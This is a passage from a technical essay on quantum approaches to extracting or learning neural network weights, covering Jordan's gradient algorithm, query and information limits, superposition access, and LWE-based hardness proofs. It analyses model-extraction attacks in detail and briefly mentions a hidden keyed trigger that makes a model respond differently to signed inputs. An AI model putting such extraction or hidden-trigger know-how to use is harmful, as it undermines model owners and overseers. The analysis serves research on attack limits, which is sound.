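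In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, for example, only the first unit is on near the point (−0.5, −1), and y = 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 there.

1. The attacker lays a 16 × 16 grid over a square of side 0.5 around the point, so that neighbouring grid points are 1/32 apart, and prepares an equal superposition of all 256.
2. They make one query, scaled so that each unit of y turns the amplitude through two full turns. A step along x₁ changes y by 6/32 and so adds 6/16 of a turn. A step along x₂ adds −3/16 of a turn.
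3. The amplitudes now form a regular wave along each axis, and the frequency of each wave is a slope. A Fourier transform on each register converts the wave into its frequency.
4. Reading the registers gives 6 and 13. The 13 stands for −3, because the count wraps round at 16.

For a network with 3,072 inputs, a quantum attacker needs 3,072 registers but only one query. A classical attacker needs 3,073 queries, one at the point itself and one for each input. When slopes fall between grid values, the quantum estimates are approximately right with high probability.

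The output has to be accurate enough to set the angles correctly. Jordan calculates that if every angle is right to within a sixteenth of a turn, the algorithm behaves ideally about 85 per cent of the time. This takes four more bits of output than the classical method needs for the same step size, so rounded answers hinder the quantum algorithm at least as much as the classical one.

*Optimizing quantum optimization algorithms via faster quantum gradient computation* (Gilyén, Arunachalam and Wiebe, 2017) covers functions that are only approximately linear. Its theorem allows large errors at one grid point in a thousand, which helps because a grid in 3,072 dimensions will usually have some corners across a crease. But it guarantees each slope only with probability two-thirds, so the attacker has to repeat the run and take the median for each slope. Applied literally, that guarantee requires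 a little over 200 runs to get all 3,072 slopes right with 99 per cent confidence, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 3,073 to about fourteen. On a perfectly flat piece, an attacker could avoid most of the repeats by asking for more digits than they need.

Gilyén and colleagues also considered a black box that returns a qubit that reads 1 with probability p(x), as many quantum programs do, instead of writing out digits. To find each slope to within ε, a classical attacker sampling from the box needs about d/ε² queries, Jordan's original method needs about √d/ε², and their improved version needs about √d/ε. They proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better for smooth functions in general. Low-degree polynomials are easier, and a flat piece of a ReLU network counts as one, although the number of queries still rises as the piece gets smaller. For a network built from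 smooth units such as GELU, the general limit may well apply. In that case, the part of the quantum speedup that depends on the number of inputs is a factor of about 55 (the square root of 3,072).

### What this would change in an extraction

Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered the signs of an image network with 3,072 inputs and 2,048 hidden units. An attacker needs at least one critical point for each hidden unit and the slopes on both sides of it. Measuring the slopes at that minimum number of points takes about 12.6 million classical queries or 4,096 ideal quantum ones. Real attacks need more critical points in the deeper layers, which raises both figures.

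Superposition queries would leave the rest of the attack much as it was. Finding a crease along a line already takes few queries, because each query can halve the interval that contains it. The attacker still has to work out which layer a crease belongs to, merge incomplete sets of weights and decide the signs, which are mostly calculations on answers already received. Classical attacks got stuck at this stage, on a 2²⁵⁶ search for signs and later on equations with too little information. Finding slopes faster would help with neither problem, and it would not reveal the weights that no critical point exposes.

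When a service returns only a label, the output has no useful slopes. With superposition access, an attacker could instead compute the distance to the boundary in some fixed direction, which takes a few dozen queries by repeated halving, and apply Jordan's algorithm to that distance. The attack would need somewhat more queries but would keep the saving from Jordan's algorithm.

Researchers have fully analysed a related problem, finding the coefficients of an unknown polynomial from its values. For one input variable and arithmetic in a finite number system, *Optimal quantum algorithm for polynomial interpolation* (Childs, van Dam and colleagues, 2015) proves that superposition queries halve the number of queries needed and that no larger saving is possible. The saving grows with the number of variables. *Quantum algorithm for multivariate polynomial interpolation* (Chen, Childs and Hung,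 2017) gives an algorithm that, for most degrees, saves a factor of about (n + 1)/2 for real polynomials in n variables, or roughly 1,500 for 3,072 variables, assuming inputs and outputs of unlimited precision. This polynomial saving, proportional to the number of inputs, is about what Jordan's algorithm would lead one to expect.

### A limit on the saving in queries

Period finding can save exponentially many queries, but Servedio and Gortler proved in *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* that no quantum algorithm can do the same for weights. In their setting, a black box holds one function from a known class, with n-bit inputs and one-bit outputs, and the learner must identify it exactly with probability at least two-thirds. A polynomial number of quantum queries is enough for a class if and only if a polynomial number of classical queries is enough. More precisely, if a quantum learner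 needs Q queries, a classical learner needs at most about nQ³.

Their proof uses two reasons why a function can be hard to identify. The first is that the class may be large. If it contains |C| functions, a quantum learner needs at least about log|C|/(2n) queries. The second is that the functions may be so alike that, in the worst case, even the best query is guaranteed to rule out only a small fraction γ of the remaining candidates. A quantum learner then needs at least about 1/√γ queries, as when Grover's algorithm searches for one marked item. A classical learner who always makes the best query needs about log|C|/γ. If a quantum learner succeeds with Q queries, log|C| is at most about 2nQ and 1/γ is at most about Q², so the classical number is at most about nQ³.

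For twenty years the conjecture was that the true gap is smaller, about Q² + nQ. Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande (2026), in *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning*, refuted it with constructions that they developed with help from the language model GPT-5.6. One of them hides a q × q table of zeros and ones in one of q² blocks. A quantum learner finds the block with Grover's algorithm and then reads the table one column at a time with Bernstein and Vazirani's, using on the order of q queries in all. A classical learner that may not use randomness needs q⁴, which matches Servedio and Gortler's limit. (A randomised one needs only about q² here, but a second construction forces it to make about Q³.)

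The theorem applies to neural networks if their weights have a fixed number of digits, and a 32-bit answer can count as 32 one-bit answers. Period finding doesn't contradict the theorem, because it reveals one fact about a function and can leave almost everything else about it unknown, while an attacker who wants a network's weights is trying to learn the whole function.

The theorem limits the number of queries, not the running time. Its classical learner keeps a list of every function that fits the answers so far, and for 1.2 million 32-bit weights that list could start with 2^38,400,000 entries, far too many for any computer to process. The theorem shows only that a manageable number of classical answers would contain enough information to identify the function. Working out the function from those answers might still be much faster on a quantum computer, and for functions built around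 factoring, it is much faster than with any published classical method.

### How many bits a query can return

Counting bits gives a more concrete limit. The image network has about 1.2 million 32-bit weights, or 38.4 million bits. The attacker has to get all of these from the answers, except any they can guess in advance.

Holevo's theorem limits how much information a superposition query can return. Nobody can retrieve more than m bits from m qubits, however many amplitudes it takes to describe them. *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (2009) explains that the limit rises to 2m bits if the sender and receiver already share entangled qubits, and that a method called dense coding reaches it. An attacker can always keep some qubits entangled with the query, so 2m is the safe limit to use. If each of the 3,072 inputs takes 32 bits and the answer takes another 32, a query returns 98,336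 qubits and so at most 196,672 bits.

| Type of query | Most bits per query | Fewest queries for 38.4 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, one of ten labels | 3.3 | 11.6 million |
| Classical, one 32-bit number | 32 | 1.2 million |
| Classical, ten 32-bit numbers | 320 | 120,000 |
| Superposition, one 32-bit number, Holevo's limit | 196,672 | 196 |
| The same, by counting distinguishable functions | 98,336 | 391 |

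The last row comes from a separate argument, which serves as a check. Farhi, Goldstone and colleagues (1999) proved in *How many functions can be distinguished with k quantum queries?* that for one-bit answers and N possible inputs, k queries can distinguish at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + … functions, where the last term is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of N. With n-bit inputs, that is about n bits per query, and Bernstein and Vazirani's algorithm achieves this rate. Childs and colleagues used a similar argument for answers with many bits. A query only changes phases, so after k queries the possible final states span at most 2^(98,336k) dimensions, and no measurement can reliably distinguish more networks than that. The extra factor of two from dense coding is not available.

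This stricter limit is 3,073 times the classical one for a single 32-bit number. One ideal run of Jordan's algorithm also replaces 3,073 classical queries, so for slopes the algorithm is already about as good as the limit allows.

Two assumptions behind the 38.4 million bits make little difference. The reordering and rescaling of units that no query can detect account for only about 79,000 bits, or 0.2 per cent. Letting the attacker fail a third of the time reduces the total by less than one bit. The size of the inputs matters more. If the network accepts only 8-bit pixel values, a query returns 24,608 qubits, and the minimum rises from 391 queries to 1,561. Trained weights are also somewhat predictable, which lowers both the classical and quantum minimums.

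These are minimums, and a real attack may need far more. Childs and colleagues note that superposition reduces the number of queries only negligibly for a table of 32-bit entries with no pattern. Jordan's algorithm does well because a flat piece of a network is so regular.

### Who can make a superposition query

Everything above assumes that the network accepts a superposition, returns the input along with the answer, and keeps no trace of either. An ordinary web service meets none of these conditions because it measures each request on arrival. If someone sent it Jordan's superposition of grid points, it would process one of them at random and return one number, which the attacker could have obtained with a classical computer.

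Interference only happens if different inputs leave no distinguishable trace anywhere. Even with the logs switched off, an ordinary chip leaves traces at every step, in its memory and in the heat it gives off. The operator would have to run the network on a quantum computer as a reversible circuit, which clears its intermediate results by running part of the calculation backwards.

An attacker could run the network on their own quantum computer, but they would need the weights to build the circuit, which would leave nothing to extract. They would also have little use for Jordan's algorithm, because anyone who has a network's formula can compute its gradient by backpropagation, the method used in training, with a small constant multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Gilyén and colleagues point out that Jordan's algorithm therefore typically gives only a constant-factor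 speedup for functions that a computer evaluates by arithmetic. They found it "extremely difficult" to think of a real application where the speedup would be exponential. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications, gives a similar caveat about access and the amount of computation the classical alternative needs.

So the only people who could run the quantum gradient algorithm on a commercial network are those who don't need it. Training a copy on the network's answers and querying the copy in superposition doesn't help, because that recovers the copy's weights, not the original's. Collecting classical answers for every grid point and loading them into a quantum computer doesn't help either. Even with only two grid values for each of the 3,072 inputs, that would take 2³⁰⁷² answers, while 3,073 are enough to calculate the slopes directly.

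The one exception, in principle, is a network that a developer distributes as an obfuscated program, which anyone can run but nobody can read. An attacker could run the program in superposition on their own quantum computer without knowing the weights. The published general methods for obfuscating programs are far too slow for a network of useful size, but a developer who planned to rely on one would have to take superposition queries seriously.

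### The same question in cryptanalysis

Cryptographers have dealt with this distinction for years, because some ciphers that are safe against classical queries fail completely against superposition queries. One is the Even–Mansour cipher, which encrypts a block x as E(x) = P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂, where P is a publicly known scrambling function and k₁ and k₂ are secret keys. The function f(x) = E(x) ⊕ P(x) has k₁ as a hidden period, because replacing x with x ⊕ k₁ only swaps the two P terms. Simon's algorithm, a simpler relative of Shor's, finds this period with a number of queries proportional to the length of the block.

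In *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016), Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues applied the idea to several classical attacks that look for two inputs with the same output. Finding such a pair takes about 2^(n/2) classical queries for n-bit blocks, or 2⁶⁴ when n is 128. When the pairs follow a hidden period, about n superposition queries are enough. *Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (2016) gives two more examples, both with established proofs of security against classical queries.

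None of this broke encryption in practice, because the device that holds the key would have to encrypt a superposition for the attacker. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the attacker a lot of power. Other cryptographers have looked for attacks that don't need superposition queries. In *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (2020), the attacker collects ordinary encrypted messages and uses the quantum computer only afterwards. The gains are much smaller in that setting, which is the one that resembles an attack on a commercial AI model.

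Superposition queries would help much less against neural networks than against the Even–Mansour cipher. They make an infeasible attack on Even–Mansour easy because the cipher has a hidden period. An ordinary ReLU network has no known equivalent, and Jordan's algorithm gains at most a factor of a few thousand in one step of an attack that already takes polynomial time.

### Quantum cloud services

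A future service could allow superposition queries, but only if its operator chose to. Today's quantum cloud services wouldn't be enough by themselves, because customers send a classical description of a circuit and get back measured results. The most likely way to allow such queries would be a service that let customers include the provider's secret network as a component of their own circuits. Customers could have legitimate reasons to want this, such as using Grover's algorithm to search for the input with the highest score. They could then also run Jordan's algorithm without a quantum connection to the provider, because the whole calculation would take place on the provider's machine.

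The provider would first have to run a large network on an error-corrected quantum computer, which would probably take too many gates to be practical for a long time. The provider could also block the attack very easily by measuring the input before it reaches the network, and customers with ordinary inputs would notice no difference.

If the hosted model were a quantum circuit, the attacker might gain less. Jordan's algorithm needs a function whose value it can write into the phase in one step. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023) explains that the single-query advantage disappears when the slopes sought are with respect to rotation angles in a trainable quantum circuit. With M such angles, the computation needed to find every slope to within ε is about M√M/ε² using the method it describes. That result concerns the angles that training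 adjusts, but many quantum models also take in their data as rotation angles, and an attacker who wanted slopes with respect to those inputs would probably face the same difficulty.

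## Networks that are hard to learn even for a quantum computer

Servedio and Gortler's theorem limits only the number of queries, so it leaves open whether a quantum computer could quickly work out a network from the answers. For networks in general, cryptography provides the best evidence that it could not. Some quite small networks can compute ciphers, and anyone who could learn those networks from their answers could also break the ciphers.

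### From a secure cipher to an unlearnable network

A few ReLU units can compute the basic steps of a cipher. Most ciphers use XOR, which gives 1 only when exactly one of two bits is 1. For bits x₁ and x₂, XOR equals max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Two units can also test whether an integer z is negative, since max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z) is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise. By combining enough of these operations, a network can carry out any fixed calculation on bits, using a secret key stored in its weights.

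The most useful calculation for this purpose is a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input and returns, for example, one bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 128 bits long and a learning method can make a billion queries to a network computing this function and produce a copy that is right on 60 per cent of inputs. Someone could then test whether a black box contains the pseudorandom function or a truly random one by running the method on the box and checking the copy on 1,000 new inputs. If the function is truly random, its earlier outputs carry no information about new inputs, so the copy will be right about 500 times. If it is pseudorandom, the copy will be right about 600 times, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The learning method would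 therefore break the pseudorandom function, so if the function is secure, no efficient method of this kind exists.

The copy in this argument can be any program that predicts the network's answers slightly better than guessing. It doesn't have to be a network or have the original's weights, so the proof rules out approximate copying as well as recovering the weights.

The classical hardness argument needs changes before it applies to a quantum attacker. A superposition query touches all 2¹²⁸ inputs at once, so no input is new to the learner afterwards. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, 2019) shows that the learner still can't extract the answers for most inputs, so its copy of a random function predicts about as well as guessing. The pseudorandom function must also withstand superposition queries, which the Even–Mansour cipher does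 not. Its security can't rest on the hardness of factoring, as in Kharitonov's 1993 proof for classical learners, because Shor's algorithm factors efficiently on a quantum computer.

### Learning with errors

The usual replacement for factoring is learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. The arithmetic is modulo some number q, which means that only the remainder after division by q counts. In an example from Ngo's *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, q is 11 and there are two unknowns:

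5s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 6

s₁ − 3s₂ ≈ 4

4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 6

The secret is (2, 3), and school algebra would find it from the exact right-hand sides, which are 5, 4 and 7. Solving the first two equations as given instead produces (8, 5), which isn't close to the secret and makes the third right-hand side 1 instead of 6. An attacker could try all 121 possible secrets here, but with hundreds of unknowns there are far too many to try. Ordinary elimination also fails, because each step adds errors together until they are too large for the answer to be recovered.

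Each equation in the learning with errors (LWE) problem has the form b = a·s + e, where a is a known list of random numbers, s is the secret and e is a small random error. Proofs mostly use the "decision" version, in which the task is only to tell such equations from ones with random right-hand sides. Oded Regev introduced LWE and showed that a fast solution would give fast quantum algorithms for certain long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points.

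Regev also built an encryption scheme on LWE. The recipient publishes the equations and keeps the secret private. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations, then adds about q/2 to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. Adding the first two equations above gives 6s₁ − s₂ ≈ 10. To send a 1, the sender adds 5, which makes the right-hand side 4 modulo 11. The recipient calculates 6 × 2 − 3 = 9 and subtracts it from 4, which gives 6 modulo 11. That is nearer to 5 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

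Decryption is therefore a weighted sum, with the secret as the weights, followed by a comparison. A unit in a neural network does almost the same thing. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that two layers of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is large enough and 0 otherwise, can decrypt messages in this scheme.

LWE needs a lot of random numbers, which makes encryption based on it bulky. Ring-LWE saves space by treating the secret as a polynomial. For example, with the rule X² = −1 and arithmetic modulo 11, multiplying the secret s = 2 + 3X by 5 + 2X gives 4 + 8X. If we write the secret as s₁ + s₂X, this multiplication gives two equations, 5s₁ − 2s₂ = 4 and 2s₁ + 5s₂ = 8, to which the scheme then adds errors. Both equations use the same random numbers, 5 and 2. For polynomials with n coefficients and the rule Xⁿ = −1, n random numbers give n equations, where plain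 LWE would need n² numbers. When n is a power of two, mathematicians call these polynomials a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. Module-LWE is an intermediate version in which the secret consists of k such polynomials, and k is called the rank.

The repeated numbers form a pattern that an attacker might exploit. For years nobody found a quantum algorithm that gained much from it, and cryptographers mostly treated Ring-LWE and plain LWE as equally hard.

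### Whether quantum examples reduce the amount of data

An attacker might have labelled data instead of queries. For this case, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, by Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf, gives a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. A learner that has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs needs on the order of

d/ε + log(1/δ)/ε

examples, where ε is the share of inputs it may get wrong and δ is its permitted chance of failure. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how rich the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The formula was already known for classical examples, and Arunachalam and de Wolf proved that it also holds for quantum example states, up to a constant factor. They proved the same for data in which some labels don't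 fit any function in the class.

Part of the argument uses a distribution chosen to make learning hard. Suppose one common input appears 96 per cent of the time, and 1,000 rare inputs, which may have any combination of labels, share the other 4 per cent equally. To get no more than 1 per cent of cases wrong, the learner must label at least three-quarters of the rare inputs correctly. It will guess half of the unseen labels correctly by chance, so it has to see about half of the rare inputs, which takes roughly 17,000 examples. A quantum example state contains all 1,001 inputs, but 96 per cent of its weight is on the common one, so each copy reveals very little about the rare ones.

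The limit assumes that the learner receives copies of the state and cannot run the process that produced them. It also allows gains within the constant factor. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) reports a quantum advantage for learners that are allowed to make many mistakes.

Quantum examples can help enormously when the inputs come from a single known distribution. When all inputs are equally likely, one quantum example reveals Bernstein and Vazirani's secret string half the time, while a classical learner needs about n examples. Grilo and two colleagues showed that a quantum computer can even find the secret in LWE in polynomial time if the equations arrive in superposition instead of one by one. LWE-based encryption assumes only that the problem is hard with ordinary equations, which are all that an eavesdropper gets.

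Like the limit on queries, the limit on examples does not restrict running time.

### Shallow networks

In 2005, Scott Aaronson listed ten "semi-grand challenges" for quantum computing theory. One was whether a quantum computer could efficiently learn circuits with a fixed number of layers. The question matters for neural networks because Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved in 1991 that networks of smooth sigmoid units compute the same yes-or-no functions as threshold circuits of the same depth, provided that the number of units and the size of the weights grow only polynomially. Arunachalam and colleagues showed that the answer to Aaronson's question is no, under several different assumptions.

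| Assumption about quantum computers | Networks | Attacker's access | What the proof rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't solve Ring-LWE in polynomial time | Threshold units, fixed number of layers | Superposition queries and quantum examples, all inputs equally likely | Learning in polynomial time |
| They can't solve Ring-LWE in quasi-polynomial time | The same | The same | Learning in quasi-polynomial time |
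| They can't solve Ring-LWE in strongly subexponential time | AND, OR and NOT gates, fixed number of layers | The same | Learning faster than a certain quasi-polynomial time |
| They can't solve plain LWE in polynomial time | Two layers of threshold units | Quantum examples only, any distribution | Learning in polynomial time |

"Strongly subexponential" here means about 2 to the power of n^(1/η), where η can be any number above 2. The result for AND, OR and NOT gates applies to learners that get at least two-thirds of inputs right. The other three results apply even to learners that barely improve on guessing.

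Only the proofs based on Ring-LWE cover superposition queries. They use a pseudorandom function that multiplies many secret polynomials together, which a threshold network can do in a fixed number of layers. The plain-LWE version multiplies matrices instead, which, according to Arunachalam and colleagues, would take a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input size.

In the plain-LWE proof, the networks decrypt messages in Regev's scheme. Anyone can make labelled examples by encrypting zeros and ones with the public key, and a good learner would turn these examples into a program for decrypting other people's messages. This nearly completes the proof for classical learners. But for a quantum learner, the attacker would have to prepare a superposition of all possible encrypted messages, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently.

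Arunachalam and colleagues got around this by giving the learner a superposition of only L³ encrypted messages, where L is the number of quantum examples it uses. The message the attacker wants to read is almost certainly not among them, so the learner's guarantee doesn't cover it. But adding it would change the state too little to detect from L copies. The learner must therefore behave almost as it would if the target message had been included, in which case the guarantee would apply.

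### ReLU networks with real inputs

The networks in those proofs take bits as inputs. An attacker who could feed in numbers like 0.5 or 0.4999 might learn more, as in the classical attacks in the second section, which followed creases. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) extended the hardness results to ReLU networks with exact outputs and real-number inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

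They built on a construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi, which wraps a network f that works on bits inside a larger one:

output = max(0, f(sign(z)) − bad(z))

The outer network first converts each real input to a bit according to its sign. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so for inputs near zero it produces a value in between, which might reveal something about the weights of f. The term bad(z) is large for those inputs and makes the output zero. Wherever the output isn't zero, f receives exact bits, and small changes to z don't affect any of f's units. The units that hold the key switch on or off only where the last unit is off. An attacker who measures slopes will therefore find only bad(z), which contains no secret, and will learn no more about f than its outputs on bits would reveal.

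Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved three main results.

One hardness result concerns statistical queries, which ask for the approximate average of some quantity over the data. It shows that no learner can learn every ReLU network with two hidden layers from a polynomial number of these queries, unless the averages are extremely precise. This limit applies to almost every method with a proven guarantee for learning networks, including a noisy form of gradient descent, the standard training method. The proof relies on no unproven assumption. Because the proof counts queries and not computing time, the limit also applies to a quantum computer that works from the same averages.

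For learners that see individual random examples, the proof relies on learning with rounding, a relative of LWE in which the right-hand side is rounded to one of a few values instead of having a random error added. Rounding is a better fit because a network always gives the same answer to the same input. A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve learning with rounding in quasi-polynomial time. The paper is about classical computers, but its argument would also turn a quantum learner into a quantum attack on learning with rounding. So if quantum computers can't solve learning with rounding in quasi-polynomial time, they can't learn these networks in polynomial time, at least from ordinary examples.

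The last result is closest to extraction. If LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of a certain fixed depth, even if it can query any real input. In the paper, the result can also be based on the hardness of the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, but Shor's algorithm solves that problem efficiently. It isn't obvious how to reconcile the fixed depth with the remark by Arunachalam and colleagues that the plain-LWE function needs a growing number of layers. For a result based on plain LWE alone, it is safer to assume networks whose depth grows slowly with input size.

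How hard a network is to learn also depends on the attacker's access. An efficient classical algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from exact answers to chosen inputs. According to *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024), the same class is hard to learn from random examples with a small amount of random noise in the answers, assuming that a continuous version of LWE is hard.

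### The lattice algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company produced the work with unreleased Claude models and had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists formed days before publication.

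CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time in a footnote. If the polynomials have n coefficients, with n a power of two, and the lattice has rank k, the time is

n^(poly(k)·log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. The algorithm solves "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and it works by exploiting the algebraic structure that makes them compact.

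The algorithm cannot currently break real encryption. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) would be only 2⁶⁴, but the formula leaves out large constants, and the rank greatly increases the number of operations needed. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the current US standards. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank.

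The new algorithm threatens hardness proofs more than real encryption, because the proofs depend only on how running time grows with n. Whether it undermines the results in the table depends on the ring, the modulus q and the size of the errors in the Ring-LWE problem they use. The ring matches, since Arunachalam and colleagues use polynomials with the rule Xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two. The learning proofs allow q to be as large as 2 to the power of n^τ, for some τ below 1, while the errors grow at most polynomially. CIRG doesn't specify which moduli and errors the attack can handle, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warns that both have an outsized effect on whether it succeeds. The attack probably applies, because LWE problems generally get easier as the modulus grows relative to the errors, and here the modulus is huge.

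If it does, the second and third assumptions in the table are false. The proofs that rely on them would then no longer rule out quasi-polynomial learning of threshold networks or faster learning of AND, OR and NOT circuits, but this would not give anyone a way to learn the networks.

The assumption in the first row still stands, because quasi-polynomial time isn't polynomial, so superposition queries may still not be enough to learn shallow threshold networks in polynomial time. But the evidence for this is much weaker than it was. Until November, the best known attacks on Ring-LWE took exponential time or close to it. Now the result relies only on the gap between quasi-polynomial and polynomial time. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, though it doesn't specifically predict a polynomial-time version.

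The results based on plain LWE stand, as do those of Chen et al. that rest on unstructured learning with rounding. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and Otto counts three companion papers that strengthen confidence in the security of these lattices. CIRG calls the findings "meaningful evidence" for the security of mainstream systems built on them. Records of a capable attacker trying and failing are unusual, but a failed search does not prove that no attack exists.

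A firm result about superposition queries is possible if the number of layers isn't fixed. The general theorem of Arunachalam and colleagues applies to any pseudorandom function that resists such queries, whatever its security rests on. With the plain-LWE function, it gives networks of logarithmic depth that a quantum computer can't learn in polynomial time. A still deeper network could compute a conventional cipher not based on lattices. Allowing more layers matters little in practice, since commercial networks already have dozens.

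### Attempts on plain LWE

So the case against a general quantum method for learning networks now rests largely on plain LWE, which has had two serious scares. In April 2024, Yilei Chen (not the Chen of the ReLU results) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain moduli and error sizes (*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen, 2024). Eight days later he acknowledged a bug in the ninth step that he couldn't fix. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces his note.

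The second scare came in August 2026 from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm inspired Shor's. His draft claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The solver receives many quantum states, each an equal superposition of (0, x) and (1, x + s), and must find the shift s, which is the same in every state. The number x is random and different each time. Measuring a state gives only one of its two halves, which reveals nothing about s because x is random. The solver therefore has to combine many states by interference before measuring anything.

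Regev had shown that solving this problem quickly would give fast quantum algorithms for lattice problems, and later work extended the link to LWE. Simon's algorithm would therefore have threatened plain LWE most directly, and with it the learning results that the November algorithm did not affect.

Daniel Simon's proposed quantum algorithm for lattice problems doesn't work. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) covers its history from the first draft to the refutation, which Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published on 15 August. They noticed that after its third step the algorithm uses only about the top third of each number it has measured. They then proved that any algorithm of this type that discards so much can guess the last bit of s only negligibly better than chance, with an advantage that shrinks like 2^(−n/3). The fault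 is therefore in the algorithm itself, and a better analysis could not fix it. They also released a computer-checkable version of the proof. Simon posted a revised draft on 8 October with a note about their result, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn it.

Researchers have made some progress on easier versions of the problem. *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) solves a generalised version in which each state has more than two terms and the modulus is a power of two. The algorithm doesn't cover the settings that would break LWE.

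Algorithms for LWE itself have also improved, but not enough to matter here. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time 2^(cn/ln ln n) for a constant c. Since ln ln n is only about 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.6 for n = 1,000,000, the running time remains almost exponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive a similarly slight gain against Ring-LWE on classical computers.

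That refutation also means that the hypothesis's stronger form is false. A proof therefore can't rely on it instead of LWE, a possibility Arunachalam and colleagues raised in 2019.

### Built networks and trained networks

The main objection to these theorems is that they concern networks nobody uses. Even if no efficient algorithm can learn every network in a class, an efficient algorithm could still learn almost every network anyone has trained. Researchers have extracted small trained networks using only classical queries, and none of those networks contained a cipher.

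A pseudorandom function has to be secure for a randomly chosen key, so a learner that succeeded for even a modest share of the keys would break it. Nearly all the networks that compute such a function are therefore hard to learn. This is why it isn't quite accurate to say, as people often do, that the theorems are about the worst case. But these networks are a tiny and peculiar part of all possible networks, and a designer who knows the key sets each network's weights.

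Training could hardly produce such a network by accident, because training is itself a learning algorithm and runs on classical computers. If a company trained its network by gradient descent on a large set of labelled examples, then the network's function was learnable from those examples at a cost the company could afford. A competitor who can get similar inputs labelled by querying the network can repeat the process, which is called distillation and works in practice. By contrast, gradient descent would fail to learn a secure pseudorandom function from examples, so a company that wanted a network to compute one would have to put the key in by hand.

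This reasoning applies to copying a network's behavior, at least approximately. It doesn't guarantee that someone can recover the exact weights, which also depend on the random starting point of training and on details that rarely affect the output. Some evidence also suggests that networks can be hard to learn without containing a cipher. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues cite proofs that networks with random weights are hard to learn once their depth grows faster than the logarithm of the input size. But those proofs cover only methods that measure how well the labels correlate with chosen functions, so they don't apply to the extraction attacks, which use chosen inputs to find creases.

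The hard networks also have to grow with the number of inputs. A classical algorithm can learn ReLU networks of a fixed size, whatever their depth, from random examples in time polynomial in the number of inputs, provided their units have no constant terms. Its running time rises so steeply with network size that it is useless for large networks, but it shows that depth alone doesn't make a network unlearnable.

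A developer could put a keyed function into a model, for instance to make it respond differently to inputs that carry a secret signature. If the function were secure, neither a classical nor a quantum attacker could learn that behaviour from the model's answers, but an attacker could still copy everything else the model does.

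## Networks that a quantum computer can learn and known classical methods cannot

A quantum computer can easily learn some functions that known classical methods cannot, and these functions are the best theoretical support for the vendors' claim. Most of them have a hidden period or something close to it, the kind of structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. The result closest to neural networks is in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025), written at Google Quantum AI.

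### A unit that repeats

Their simplest target is a network with a single unit:

f(x) = cos(2π x·w)

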